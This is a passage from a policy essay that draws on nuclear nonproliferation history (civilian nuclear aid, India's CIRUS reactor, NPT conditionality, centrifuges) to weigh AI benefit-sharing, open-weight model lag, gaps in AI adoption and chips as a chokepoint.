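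Reverse causation is still a problem for Kroenig's narrower category. Governments that want a bomb are the most likely to buy a reprocessing plant, which is hard to justify economically for a country with only a few reactors. But the physical link to a weapon is much clearer, because these plants make fissile material, and that is the hardest part of building a bomb. France secretly helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant from the late 1950s. Israel already wanted the option of a weapon, so French help explains its ability to build one better than its intention to.

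Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied help from an international agency, the IAEA, whose technical cooperation programme supplies equipment, training and advice. According to Miller's summary of the research, countries that received the agency's technical aid on the fuel cycle (the steps for turning uranium into fuel and handling it after use) were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. An agency has less reason than a great power to reward allies, so studying its aid should reduce one source of bias. But governments still choose which projects to request, and one that wants a bomb would presumably request help with the fuel cycle.

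### India's CIRUS reactor

India's first nuclear explosion used plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that would count as ordinary help under Kroenig's definition. Canada supplied the reactor, which was near Bombay and began operating in 1960, and the United States sold India heavy water for it. India promised both countries that it would use what they provided only for peaceful purposes. Neither supplier obtained the right to send inspectors, and the IAEA had not yet opened when India made its promises.

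CIRUS ran on natural uranium, and India built its own reprocessing plant next to the reactor to separate plutonium from the used fuel. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

India's promise had two weaknesses. Without inspectors, the suppliers had no agreed way to check where the plutonium was or to object when India separated it. The promise also said "peaceful" without excluding nuclear explosives, so India could claim to have kept it. Inspection would have helped with the first weakness, but only a more exact promise could have dealt with the second.

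Better information might not have been enough either. Miller finds that American intelligence generally estimated India's weapons progress correctly or overestimated it. The suppliers lacked a clear breach they could point to and a penalty they were prepared to maintain. The United States imposed sanctions on India in the late 1970s, then waived them because they conflicted with other foreign-policy aims. In 2005, partly to counter China's growing power, President George W. Bush agreed to reopen nuclear trade with India, which had still not joined the NPT.

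India also kept the reactor and the plutonium made in it. Canada refused further nuclear trade, but the reactor was already running. In the earlier condition for keeping a promise, s is the share of the benefit that survives expulsion, and here it was high for the goods that mattered most to a weapons programme.

The Indian case supports Fuhrmann's suspicion of seemingly harmless help, but CIRUS was an unusually good source of plutonium. A small research reactor that burns low-enriched uranium would have been much less useful to India. Kroenig's distinction still matters because India had to do the reprocessing itself. The CIRUS deal did not include a reprocessing plant, though the chemistry had been public since the 1955 Geneva conference.

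### Power reactors and the bomb

Miller asks whether countries that generate nuclear electricity, or are building reactors to do so, are more likely to seek weapons. This is a narrower question than Fuhrmann's, since it leaves out research reactors. By his count, 28 countries had such an energy programme at some time between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 countries that pursued one from 1954 onwards, only five had started an energy programme first. Only one of those five, Argentina, had a working power reactor beforehand, and scholars dispute whether it ever intended to build a weapon.

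The comparison in the table counts a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor in operation or under construction.

| Miller's comparison | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, 1954–2000 | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes since 1954 that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
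| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of weapons pursuit in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

The apparent danger in the top row depends on how an energy programme is defined. If only working reactors count, the annual chance of starting a weapons programme is 0.17 per cent in countries with a working reactor and 0.25 per cent in the rest. Countries with energy programmes also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which would make a bomb easier to build in any case.

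To separate these influences, Miller uses logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event. In simplified form,

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + bE + controls

where q is the chance that a country starts a weapons programme in a given year, and E is 1 if it has an energy programme and 0 if it has none. Raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power b gives the odds ratio, the number by which an energy programme multiplies the odds.

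When Miller adjusts only for time, the odds ratio is about 2.7 (b = 1.0), just short of statistical significance. When he also adjusts for industrial capacity and income per head, the ratio drops to 1.4 and is far from significant. Industrial capacity has an odds ratio of 7.24. A ratio of 1.4 would raise the 0.20 per cent annual rate in the table to about 0.28 per cent. A country's chance of starting a weapons programme over 30 years would then rise from roughly 6 per cent to roughly 8 per cent.

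Miller runs nine versions of this test, combining three measures of an energy programme with three sets of controls. Seven suggest that energy programmes slightly reduce the odds of seeking a bomb, but none of the nine results is statistically significant. He leaves cooperation agreements, sensitive assistance and NPT membership out of the controls because an energy programme might lead to weapons through any of them, and controlling for them could hide part of its effect.

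These tests have little power to detect a moderate effect, as Miller acknowledges. His percentages imply that countries started 15 weapons programmes in about 6,200 country-years (one country observed for one year), and only one of those starts was in a country with a working power reactor. Countries with a working reactor account for 592 of the country-years, and would have had about 1.5 starts at the same rate as countries without one. If reactors doubled that rate, the expected number would be about three, but one or none would still occur by chance roughly a fifth of the time. The data are still good evidence against a very large effect.

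The results on building a bomb are just as fragile. Miller treats North Korea as having had no energy programme, because construction of its only large civilian power reactors had stopped before it acquired weapons. If he counted it as having had one, the success rates would be 50 per cent with an energy programme and under 30 per cent without. Two other datasets, which date weapons programmes differently, provide almost no evidence that an energy programme helps a country succeed.

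To reduce the risk of reverse causation, Miller measures whether a country has an energy programme one year and whether it starts seeking weapons the next. But countries can plan for weapons more than a year ahead. Sweden created its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapons programme, long before it had a power reactor. Such planning would make energy programmes look more likely to lead to weapons than they are, so it cannot explain why Miller finds so little danger. A more worrying possibility is that countries with energy programmes were less likely to seek weapons for reasons his controls miss.

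### Why help could discourage a weapons programme

Miller accepts that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also has political effects that work against building one. Foreign governments watch a country with power reactors closely, and its reactors, scientists and purchases give their intelligence agencies more to observe. The table fits this argument, though the extra scrutiny seems to have made American analysts more suspicious but not much more accurate. Their assessments were right about 37 per cent of the time for countries with energy programmes and 33 per cent for those without. The sample is only 60 declassified assessments, and the US government may have been slower to release its worst mistakes.

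Dependence on imports is the other restraint. Most power reactors need enriched fuel, which few countries can make. A government that relies on these reactors for electricity could lose a great deal if suppliers stop shipments. Because a country faces this risk only after it has built an energy programme, sharing can create the leverage that later discourages a breach.

Sweden shows how this could happen even when a civilian programme was meant to support a bomb. By the early 1960s Sweden had heavy water from the United States, but using it for weapons would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. It had no reprocessing plant and could not justify one on civilian grounds until about 1975. Swedish officials also found that reactors using enriched American fuel made more financial sense, and the United States kept the price of that fuel low to encourage this choice. Those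 reactors came with American inspection and made plutonium less suited to weapons, so the civilian programme gradually made a bomb harder to build.

Taiwan and South Korea had already launched weapons programmes when they began building power reactors in the 1970s. Most of the Taiwanese officials at a 1977 meeting argued for accepting American demands because nuclear plants would soon produce half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Both governments gave up their programmes by the end of the decade. Washington had also threatened to reduce its military protection and cut foreign aid, so nobody can say how much the nuclear trade contributed by itself.

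Japan only partly fits Fuhrmann's claim about bureaucracies. Its nuclear establishment became powerful, as he would expect, but used its influence against a weapons programme to protect foreign trade. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, Japanese nuclear industry officials opposed even considering a bomb. A nuclear industry that depends on imports may have more to lose from a weapons programme than one that can supply itself.

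Miller's four examples of restraint were all allies or friends of the United States, and he describes them as easy cases for his argument. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired weapons while they had energy programmes. France faced no American sanctions, and India and Pakistan both benefited from American waivers. South Africa's leaders believed that giving up the bomb would not end the sanctions, which were also a response to apartheid. Dependence could restrain these governments only if suppliers were willing to use it and would restore trade once a government complied.

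Miller and Fuhrmann contradict each other less directly than their titles suggest. Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons but did not start building a power reactor before 2010. Fuhrmann's data also list all five as having signed agreements related to nuclear power. Miller therefore treats them as countries with weapons programmes but no energy programmes, while Fuhrmann can count them as recipients of civilian help that went on to seek weapons, provided the agreement came first.

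Miller and Fuhrmann still disagree about help with nuclear power. Miller reports that Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) separates agreements by type and links nuclear power agreements to a higher chance that a country pursues weapons. Miller objects that many of these agreements never led to a reactor. He adds that testing whether nuclear knowledge in general is associated with proliferation would be nearly circular, because nobody can build a bomb without it. The two agree that nuclear knowledge makes a country more able to build a bomb, but it remains unsettled whether civilian help makes governments want one, and whether dependence on suppliers later outweighs that temptation.

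### Whether help bought treaty membership

At first the United States did not use nuclear supplies to bring countries into the NPT. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ruled out "arm twisting" of states that had not joined. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) uses government documents to show how India's nuclear test changed this policy. Five days after the test, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, ordered a review of whether the United States should press other countries to join.

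Canada went further in December 1974, when it announced much stricter conditions for nuclear exports. It later required new customers to ratify the NPT, and explicitly made uranium for Italy and a reactor for South Korea conditional on ratification. South Korea ratified in 1975. O'Mahoney argues that the Canadian threat caused this, whereas many scholars, including Miller in earlier work, had credited the United States.

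Nixon and Kissinger secretly told the Japanese government that they did not want it to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that China would remain unsure whether Japan might build a bomb. American officials later had to reverse this policy. After 1974 they repeatedly reassured Tokyo that they now wanted it to ratify, and led it to worry that its nuclear supplies might depend on doing so. Japan ratified the treaty in June 1976.

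In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) uses case studies to examine how governments decided whether to join non-proliferation agreements. After the Indian test made the risks of nuclear assistance obvious, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining such agreements, and Gibbons finds that this was an effective way to persuade governments to join. She argues that studies like Fuhrmann's overlook this benefit. A country that has joined the treaty also faces more serious consequences if it later decides to build a bomb.

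There is statistical evidence against a simple trade of this kind. According to O'Mahoney's summary, Fuhrmann found that NPT members were on average no more likely than other states to sign a nuclear cooperation agreement, and may have been less likely. Dane Swango concluded from diplomatic records that the negotiating parties did not see the treaty as an exchange of nuclear help for promises, and that the United States was unwilling to use fuel supplies as leverage.

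Timing can largely explain why these findings differ. An average over half a century includes the many agreements that suppliers signed before the NPT existed or in the years before 1974, when they seldom required membership. O'Mahoney's evidence comes from a short period when two suppliers had decided to be strict, and it concerns governments that were already close to a decision. The head of the American arms control agency recommended concentrating on Japan and Italy for that reason. A conditional offer may persuade a hesitant government to sign, but not one determined to keep its options open.

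Documents are better than a regression for dealing with reverse causation, because they record what officials feared and what they were told. They can show that the Japanese government worried about its nuclear fuel supply before it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not whether it would have ratified a few years later anyway. They also can't show whether ratification stopped Japan from building a weapon, because American protection and strong public opposition to the bomb already gave it reasons not to.

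Later American efforts show that a supplier can lose influence. The Arms Control Association's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, a review of Gibbons's book, describes campaigns to win adoption of the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The campaigns succeeded in Japan and Indonesia but failed in Egypt. Gibbons (2021) notes that Egypt has since arranged Russian and Chinese help with its planned reactors at El Dabaa while still refusing the protocol. It therefore had little reason to concede to Washington.

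### What the nuclear findings can say about AI

No comparable study exists for AI. Fuhrmann and Miller could count agreements or reactors over roughly 50 years and match them to the date when a government took important steps towards a bomb. Governments have made few deals that trade access to AI for restraint, and researchers have not agreed on what event marks the start of a dangerous AI programme. Open-weight models also make comparison harder because they leave no group of countries without access.

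Fuhrmann's argument about skills probably applies most directly to AI. Teaching foreign engineers to train and adapt AI models raises their country's ability whatever the purpose of the course, much as teaching reactor physics did. This does not show that the training would make a government want to misuse AI. In the nuclear case, the evidence for an effect on motive was weaker than the evidence for an effect on ability, and for AI there is no record to test it on.

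Kroenig's distinction could help a supplier sort its AI exports, but someone would first have to decide which exports are sensitive. The weights of a model with dangerous capabilities and the detailed methods for training one are plausible candidates, while hosted use of a weaker model looks more like ordinary help. CIRUS is a reason to ask what a recipient could add for itself, because India obtained bomb material from that research reactor by building a reprocessing plant. A recipient that holds a model's weights could take a similar step by removing the model's protections, which usually requires much less compute than the original training.

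The restraint that Miller attributes to dependence would apply only where an AI recipient needs continuing supplies and values them highly. A government that runs its tax system on a foreign company's hosted model could be in that position, but one that has downloaded the weights and owns enough chips to run them would have less to fear from a cut-off. The nuclear cases suggest that even among dependent governments, the threat of a cut-off works best on a friendly one that trusts the supplier to resume deliveries.

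The findings on NPT membership are relevant to proposals such as Chips for Peace. Even if many countries joined, the benefits on offer might not be the reason, because governments that already worried about AI would probably sign first, and some of them would have passed similar laws without subsidised compute. To find out what the offer had achieved, a researcher would have to look at the hesitant governments, as O'Mahoney did with Italy and Japan, and then check whether they enforced the rules after receiving the chips.

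## What recipients gain that they could not get anyway

An offer of access can secure restraint only if the recipient can't get much the same thing elsewhere on easier terms. In the earlier condition for keeping a promise, V is the value of continued access beyond the outside option. In the mid-1950s V was high for most governments that wanted a reactor. For AI it may be much lower, because companies already sell their models almost everywhere and some give them away.

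### What nuclear recipients could not get elsewhere

In 1955 only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had plants that could enrich uranium, and the technology stayed secret even after the Geneva conference. A government that wanted a reactor using enriched fuel had to get that fuel from one of the three. It could avoid enrichment by using natural uranium, as Norway did in 1951 with Dutch uranium and its own heavy water, but few of America's partners had Norway's physicists or its heavy-water plant. From 1955 the United States also made a generous offer to pay half the price of a research reactor, up to $350,000.

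Recipients gained less than was promised at the exhibitions, since cheap nuclear power was still years away. But the training, isotopes and prestige that came with a research reactor were hard to get from anyone but the United States until the Soviet Union began its rival programme. That programme lowered V because a government could now get something similar without admitting inspectors, even though an American reactor was as useful as before.

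Many developing countries later received most of their nuclear help from the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, often for cancer treatment or farming. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar eradicate the tsetse fly by releasing males sterilised with radiation. But the sums are small. In the early 2020s the fund behind the programme aimed to raise roughly €90 million a year for about 150 countries and territories, or about €600,000 each, while a large power reactor costs billions.

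Governments choose whether to pay into the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund, but they must pay their share of the regular budget, which covers inspections. Developing countries have complained for decades that assistance lacks the assured funding that inspections have. Joining the NPT did little to improve a country's access to this assistance, since any IAEA member can apply for it. Pakistan has received it without ever signing the treaty.

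### Whether markets already spread AI

Dennis and colleagues list redundancy as the first challenge to benefit-sharing. If market forces will spread AI's benefits widely and quickly, a sharing programme adds nothing. They see some reason to expect this, because poorer countries have growing populations and rising incomes, and software is easier to distribute than machinery. By January 2025, people in most countries could already use the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The countries that the companies excluded were mostly at odds with the United States, such as China, Russia and Iran, and few were simply poor.

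Excluding a country may not keep AI out of it. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI grew by 31 per cent in Iran, 28 per cent in Belarus and 25 per cent in Russia between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 18 per cent worldwide. None of the three chatbots was officially available in these countries at the start of 2025, so people presumably used other models or found a way round the block. The estimates are based on data from Microsoft's own products, which may be less reliable in countries where the company does little business.

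The same estimates show that use is uneven. About 17.8 per cent of working-age people worldwide used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 70.1 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3 per cent in the United States. The figure was 27.5 per cent in the Global North and 15.4 per cent in the Global South. Microsoft stresses that this gap is widening, and it grew from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points in less than a year. Markets are spreading AI in both regions, but the South is not catching up in relative terms either. Use grew by 20 per cent in the North and 18 per cent in the South, so the ratio between them hardly changed.

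Differences by income are larger. World Bank figures from April 2025, reported in Chiang Rai Times' *AI Named Key Opportunity for Developing Nations* (2026), show that 24 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and under 1 per cent in low-income ones. The upper-middle figure understates AI use because that group includes China, where people use Chinese chatbots instead. The low-income figure is harder to discount because it counts only people who are already online. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Microsoft's method, also found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP across 147 economies.

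Surveys of businesses show slower adoption even in rich countries. In OECD countries, most of which are rich, 20 per cent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, and 52 per cent of large firms did, according to WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026). The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* reports that 23 per cent of formal firms in India and 43 per cent of firms in the United States use AI, with a wider gap for advanced uses. The American figure is more than twice the OECD average, which suggests that the surveys define AI use differently, so only comparisons within each survey are safe.

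The redundancy objection therefore applies to access to ordinary AI models, but not to their use. When a supplier offers a low-income country a chatbot, most internet users there can already get one but seldom use it.

### How long a country without frontier access would wait

A supplier might reply that its best models are worth more than those anyone can download. How much more depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding how much earlier a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, reached the same score as a new open-weight model.

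In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months. It measures the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The uncertainty ranges on these scores span several points, so the lag for any single model is approximate.

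In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyberattack skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

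Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects later estimates, including one from October 2026 that puts the cyber lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so their results don't show that the lag grew over the summer.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
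| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyberattack skills | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack skills | 6–7 |

The true lag could be longer. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and *How far behind are open models*, which compares public tests with private ones, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. If that applied to Epoch's index, the lag would be nearly eight months instead of four. AISI also warns that its result cannot predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers later found that Moonshot's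 Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored about 51 on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

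How much a country loses by staying a few months behind depends on how the value of AI grows. Suppose each month of progress raises the value of AI to the country by $1 million a month. After five years, frontier models are worth $60 million a month, and open-weight models four to seven months behind are worth $53 million to $56 million. V, the difference, is then only $4 million to $7 million a month. In the earlier example, the threat of expulsion deterred breaches worth up to 40 per cent of V, which here would be $1.6 million to $2.8 million a month. The supplier has no leverage over the remaining $53 million to $56 million, because the country could get that value from open-weight models anyway.

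If the value compounds instead, the loss never shrinks in proportion. Where it doubles every D months, a country L months behind gives up this share of it:

1 − 2^(−L/D)

If the value of AI doubles every 12 months, a four-month lag reduces the value a recipient gets by 21 per cent and a seven-month lag reduces it by 33 per cent, for as long as the lag lasts. A government that expects growth this fast has much more reason to accept conditions for frontier access.

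Both calculations assume that the country puts each model to use on the day it appears, which few governments could do. A ministry that needs two years to buy and install an AI system can build it around today's open-weight model and swap in a better one before launch. The lag between closed and open-weight models matters far more in cybersecurity. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities from an open-weight one. A country outside the supplier's early-access programme cannot use the time this way.

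The outside option also depends on other people's decisions. Nearly all the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's table come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing new ones. Alibaba already offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a hosted service. If these companies stopped publishing, a country would keep the weights it had downloaded, but its lag would grow every month.

A ministry also needs suitable hardware and reliable electricity to run the models. An earlier Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, consists of 235 billion numbers, which fill 235 gigabytes of memory when stored at one byte each. A graphics card for a home computer usually has between 8 and 32 gigabytes, so a ministry that cannot afford a suitable server has to use a smaller model. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for such a card match the frontier within a year or less. A ministry with one good graphics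 card might therefore be a year behind the frontier, and one with a suitable server might be four to seven months behind.

### When the model is free and the rest is scarce

The main reply to the redundancy objection is that having a model is different from benefiting from it. In the blog post with the Indian survey, the World Bank says that technology is no longer the biggest bottleneck. Firms and governments also need electricity, internet connections, organised data, skilled staff and competent management. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 900 million people are still offline. The region has 18 per cent of the world's population but 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, so its capacity per person is about a thirtieth of the world average. Only 5 per cent of its data centres are ready for AI.

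Microsoft's figures allow a rough estimate of how much such shortages matter. In the Global North, 70.1 per cent of people have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2 per cent in the Global South. The number of AI users equals 39 per cent of the skilled group in the North and 32 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's level of skills and its ratio of AI users to skilled people stayed at 32 per cent, about 22 per cent of its people would use AI instead of 15.4 per cent, closing more than half of the gap with the North. The estimate is crude because the figures come from different sources and years, and people with digital skills also tend to have more money and better connections.

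Language affects AI use among people who already have both. Microsoft attributes part of Asia's recent growth to models that work better in Asian languages. In South Korea, AI use rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released a model with much better Korean. This is a correlation, and Microsoft sells AI products, but the explanation is plausible. Companies have a commercial reason to make their models better in Korean or Hindi, and much less reason to do so for a language with few paying customers. Of the 14 languages in the test Microsoft cites, only Swahili and Yoruba come from sub-Saharan Africa.

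The World Bank has given two different forecasts of how much developing economies will gain from AI. Its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) says they could achieve a century's development in a decade if governments quickly close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. A year earlier, according to the Chiang Rai Times, the Bank expected modest gains in the near term, and smaller ones in poorer economies. The forecasts cover different periods, but a government deciding what to promise in return for AI would do better to plan on the modest one. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) likewise argues that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems.

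### Which offers would add most

The list below ranks the offers by how much each would add to what a recipient could get without a bargain, from most to least. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above, because nobody has tested these offers against one another, and adjacent offers could easily swap places.

| Rank | Low-income recipient | Middle-income recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electricity and internet connections | Trained staff and help for firms |
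| 2 | Local-language data and adapted tools | Computing capacity |
| 3 | Trained staff | More reliable electricity and faster broadband |
| 4 | Computing capacity | Early access to the most capable models |
| 5 | Early access to the most capable models | Local-language data and adapted tools |
| 6 | Ordinary access to a model | Ordinary access to a model |

A low-income country needs electricity and internet connections first because the other offers depend on them. They are not enough by themselves, since even among internet users in those countries, under 1 per cent used ChatGPT in 2025. They also give a supplier little leverage. The supplier can't take back a power line, so an expelled country keeps most of the benefit, and development banks finance such projects without asking for promises about AI.

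Adapted tools rank second for the same country because the market is least likely to supply them. The World Bank recommends what it calls small AI, meaning cheap, single-task tools that need little bandwidth or computing power. Such tools already help farmers, teachers and health workers. Staff come next because someone still has to collect the local data and train the people who will use the tools. A middle-income country with a widely spoken language needs less of this help because companies are improving their models in that language anyway.

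For a middle-income country, the evidence favours help with skills. Indian firms lag furthest behind American firms in advanced uses of AI, and the World Bank advises South Asian governments to strengthen skills, infrastructure and the business environment so that firms can move beyond routine tasks. A shortage of specialised skills also holds back smaller firms in OECD countries, so higher incomes alone don't solve the problem.

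Computing capacity is a close second. The United States and China have 86 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025), and chips, unlike weights, cannot be downloaded. But a lack of local data centres may not limit use, since customers can rent capacity abroad. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, says in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026) that developing economies need neither large models nor big data centres to benefit. Capacity at home is worth more to a government that wants to keep its data in the country or build an AI industry, and less to a low-income country where the reliable electricity a data centre needs is already short. Several such countries could share a data centre, as the World Bank suggests for Africa.

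Extra electricity and bandwidth rank third for middle-income countries, below computing capacity, because these governments can more easily borrow to build the infrastructure. The need is probably greater than that rank implies, since shortages of both hold back AI in South Asia. Early access to the most capable models ranks fourth, mainly for its value in cybersecurity. A middle-income country is more likely than a poorer one to have large banks and software firms to protect, and enough engineers to fix the vulnerabilities the models find.

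Ordinary access to a model ranks last in both columns, although it may be the simplest thing for a supplier to give. AISI compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents. A supplier that gave away Opus 4.5 for such work would provide $12.50 of service per task but save the recipient only 28 cents, because the recipient could use DeepSeek V4-Pro instead.

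## Control of the scarce input: fissile material and AI chips

A supplier has little to bargain with if recipients can download a model that is nearly as good. Physical inputs are harder to replace. An input is a chokepoint if a dangerous use requires it and few suppliers control it. Those suppliers can refuse to sell to governments that reject their conditions. Fissile material was a chokepoint for nuclear weapons, although a weaker one after centrifuges spread. Chips for Peace and Belfield's chip agreement both assume that advanced chips are a chokepoint for frontier AI.

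### The fixed amount a bomb needs

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium*, 2021). Producing that material is the hardest part of building a weapon.

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is the approximate amount with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 per cent or more). For uranium below 20 per cent, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly the amount in ten tonnes of natural uranium. These figures allow for losses during processing, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

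The type of material also affects how much warning inspectors get. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, and three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium.

*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes the physicist Ed Lyman, who traces the uranium figures of 25 and 75 kilograms to the agency's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980. The 2022 edition still gives the same figures. A skilled designer may need less than a significant quantity, but physics sets a minimum that research cannot remove.

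### What centrifuges changed

The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through thousands of fine barriers. Few countries could build a plant on that scale, and none could hide it. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes a description by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, in which the plant at its peak employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

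A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, and a plant passes the gas through many centrifuges in turn. According to Kemp, by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. He thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

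*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could block. According to MIT News, Kemp found that existing controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. Some governments also saved time by acquiring foreign designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan brought centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, then sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya.

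Having the designs did not make enrichment quick. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and did not test a complete group of 164 machines until 2006. Libya bought centrifuges and never produced a weapon. Kemp's evidence shows that controls on equipment cannot indefinitely keep a determined government from enriching uranium, but a delay of nearly twenty years leaves a lot of time for diplomacy. Most governments able to build centrifuges have not built bombs, so Kemp looks to politics and governments' motives for restraint.

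Centrifuges made 25 kilograms of uranium-235 much cheaper to produce. They did not reduce the amount that a bomb needs.

### How far a chip resembles uranium

The most detailed version of the comparison is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, including O'Keefe and Belfield. Mines and mills turn uranium ore into concentrate, which enrichment plants turn into low- or high-enriched uranium. In AI, factories make chips, which developers use to train models below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor, and both lead to products with safe and harmful uses.

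O'Keefe treats chips as the counterpart of highly enriched uranium, but Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is closer to a centrifuge. It processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium gas, and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant. The distinction matters to a supplier because a chip can train one model after another, while uranium can be used in only one bomb. The trained model is also reusable, and if its weights leak or the developer publishes them, other people can skip the training.

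Chips are in some ways easier for a supplier to control than nuclear goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules among governments, controls dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on only one manufacturer. Manufacturers can also count chips and give them serial numbers, and the data centres needed for frontier training are conspicuous.

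A box of chips is much harder to spot than a data centre. Border guards and inspectors can detect nuclear material by its radiation, but chips give off none. Ordinary demand for chips is also enormous, and a hospital, a bank and a weapons laboratory may all order the same one. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing and non-AI chips out of any controls. This protects civilian users but leaves a growing amount of useful computing power uncontrolled.

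### Who can make advanced chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips. It relies on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, from the Dutch company ASML. The American company Nvidia dominates chip design, but its position is less secure. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it develops with Google in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement. TSMC also manufactures the Broadcom chips, so a second successful designer does little to reduce dependence on TSMC for fabrication.

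The AI Frontiers article argued in 2025 that this concentration is temporary, because Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, which the controls increase. Their output was still small in 2026. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips that year, roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the estimate for the United States, which is about 6.89 million. The Hudson Institute also says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

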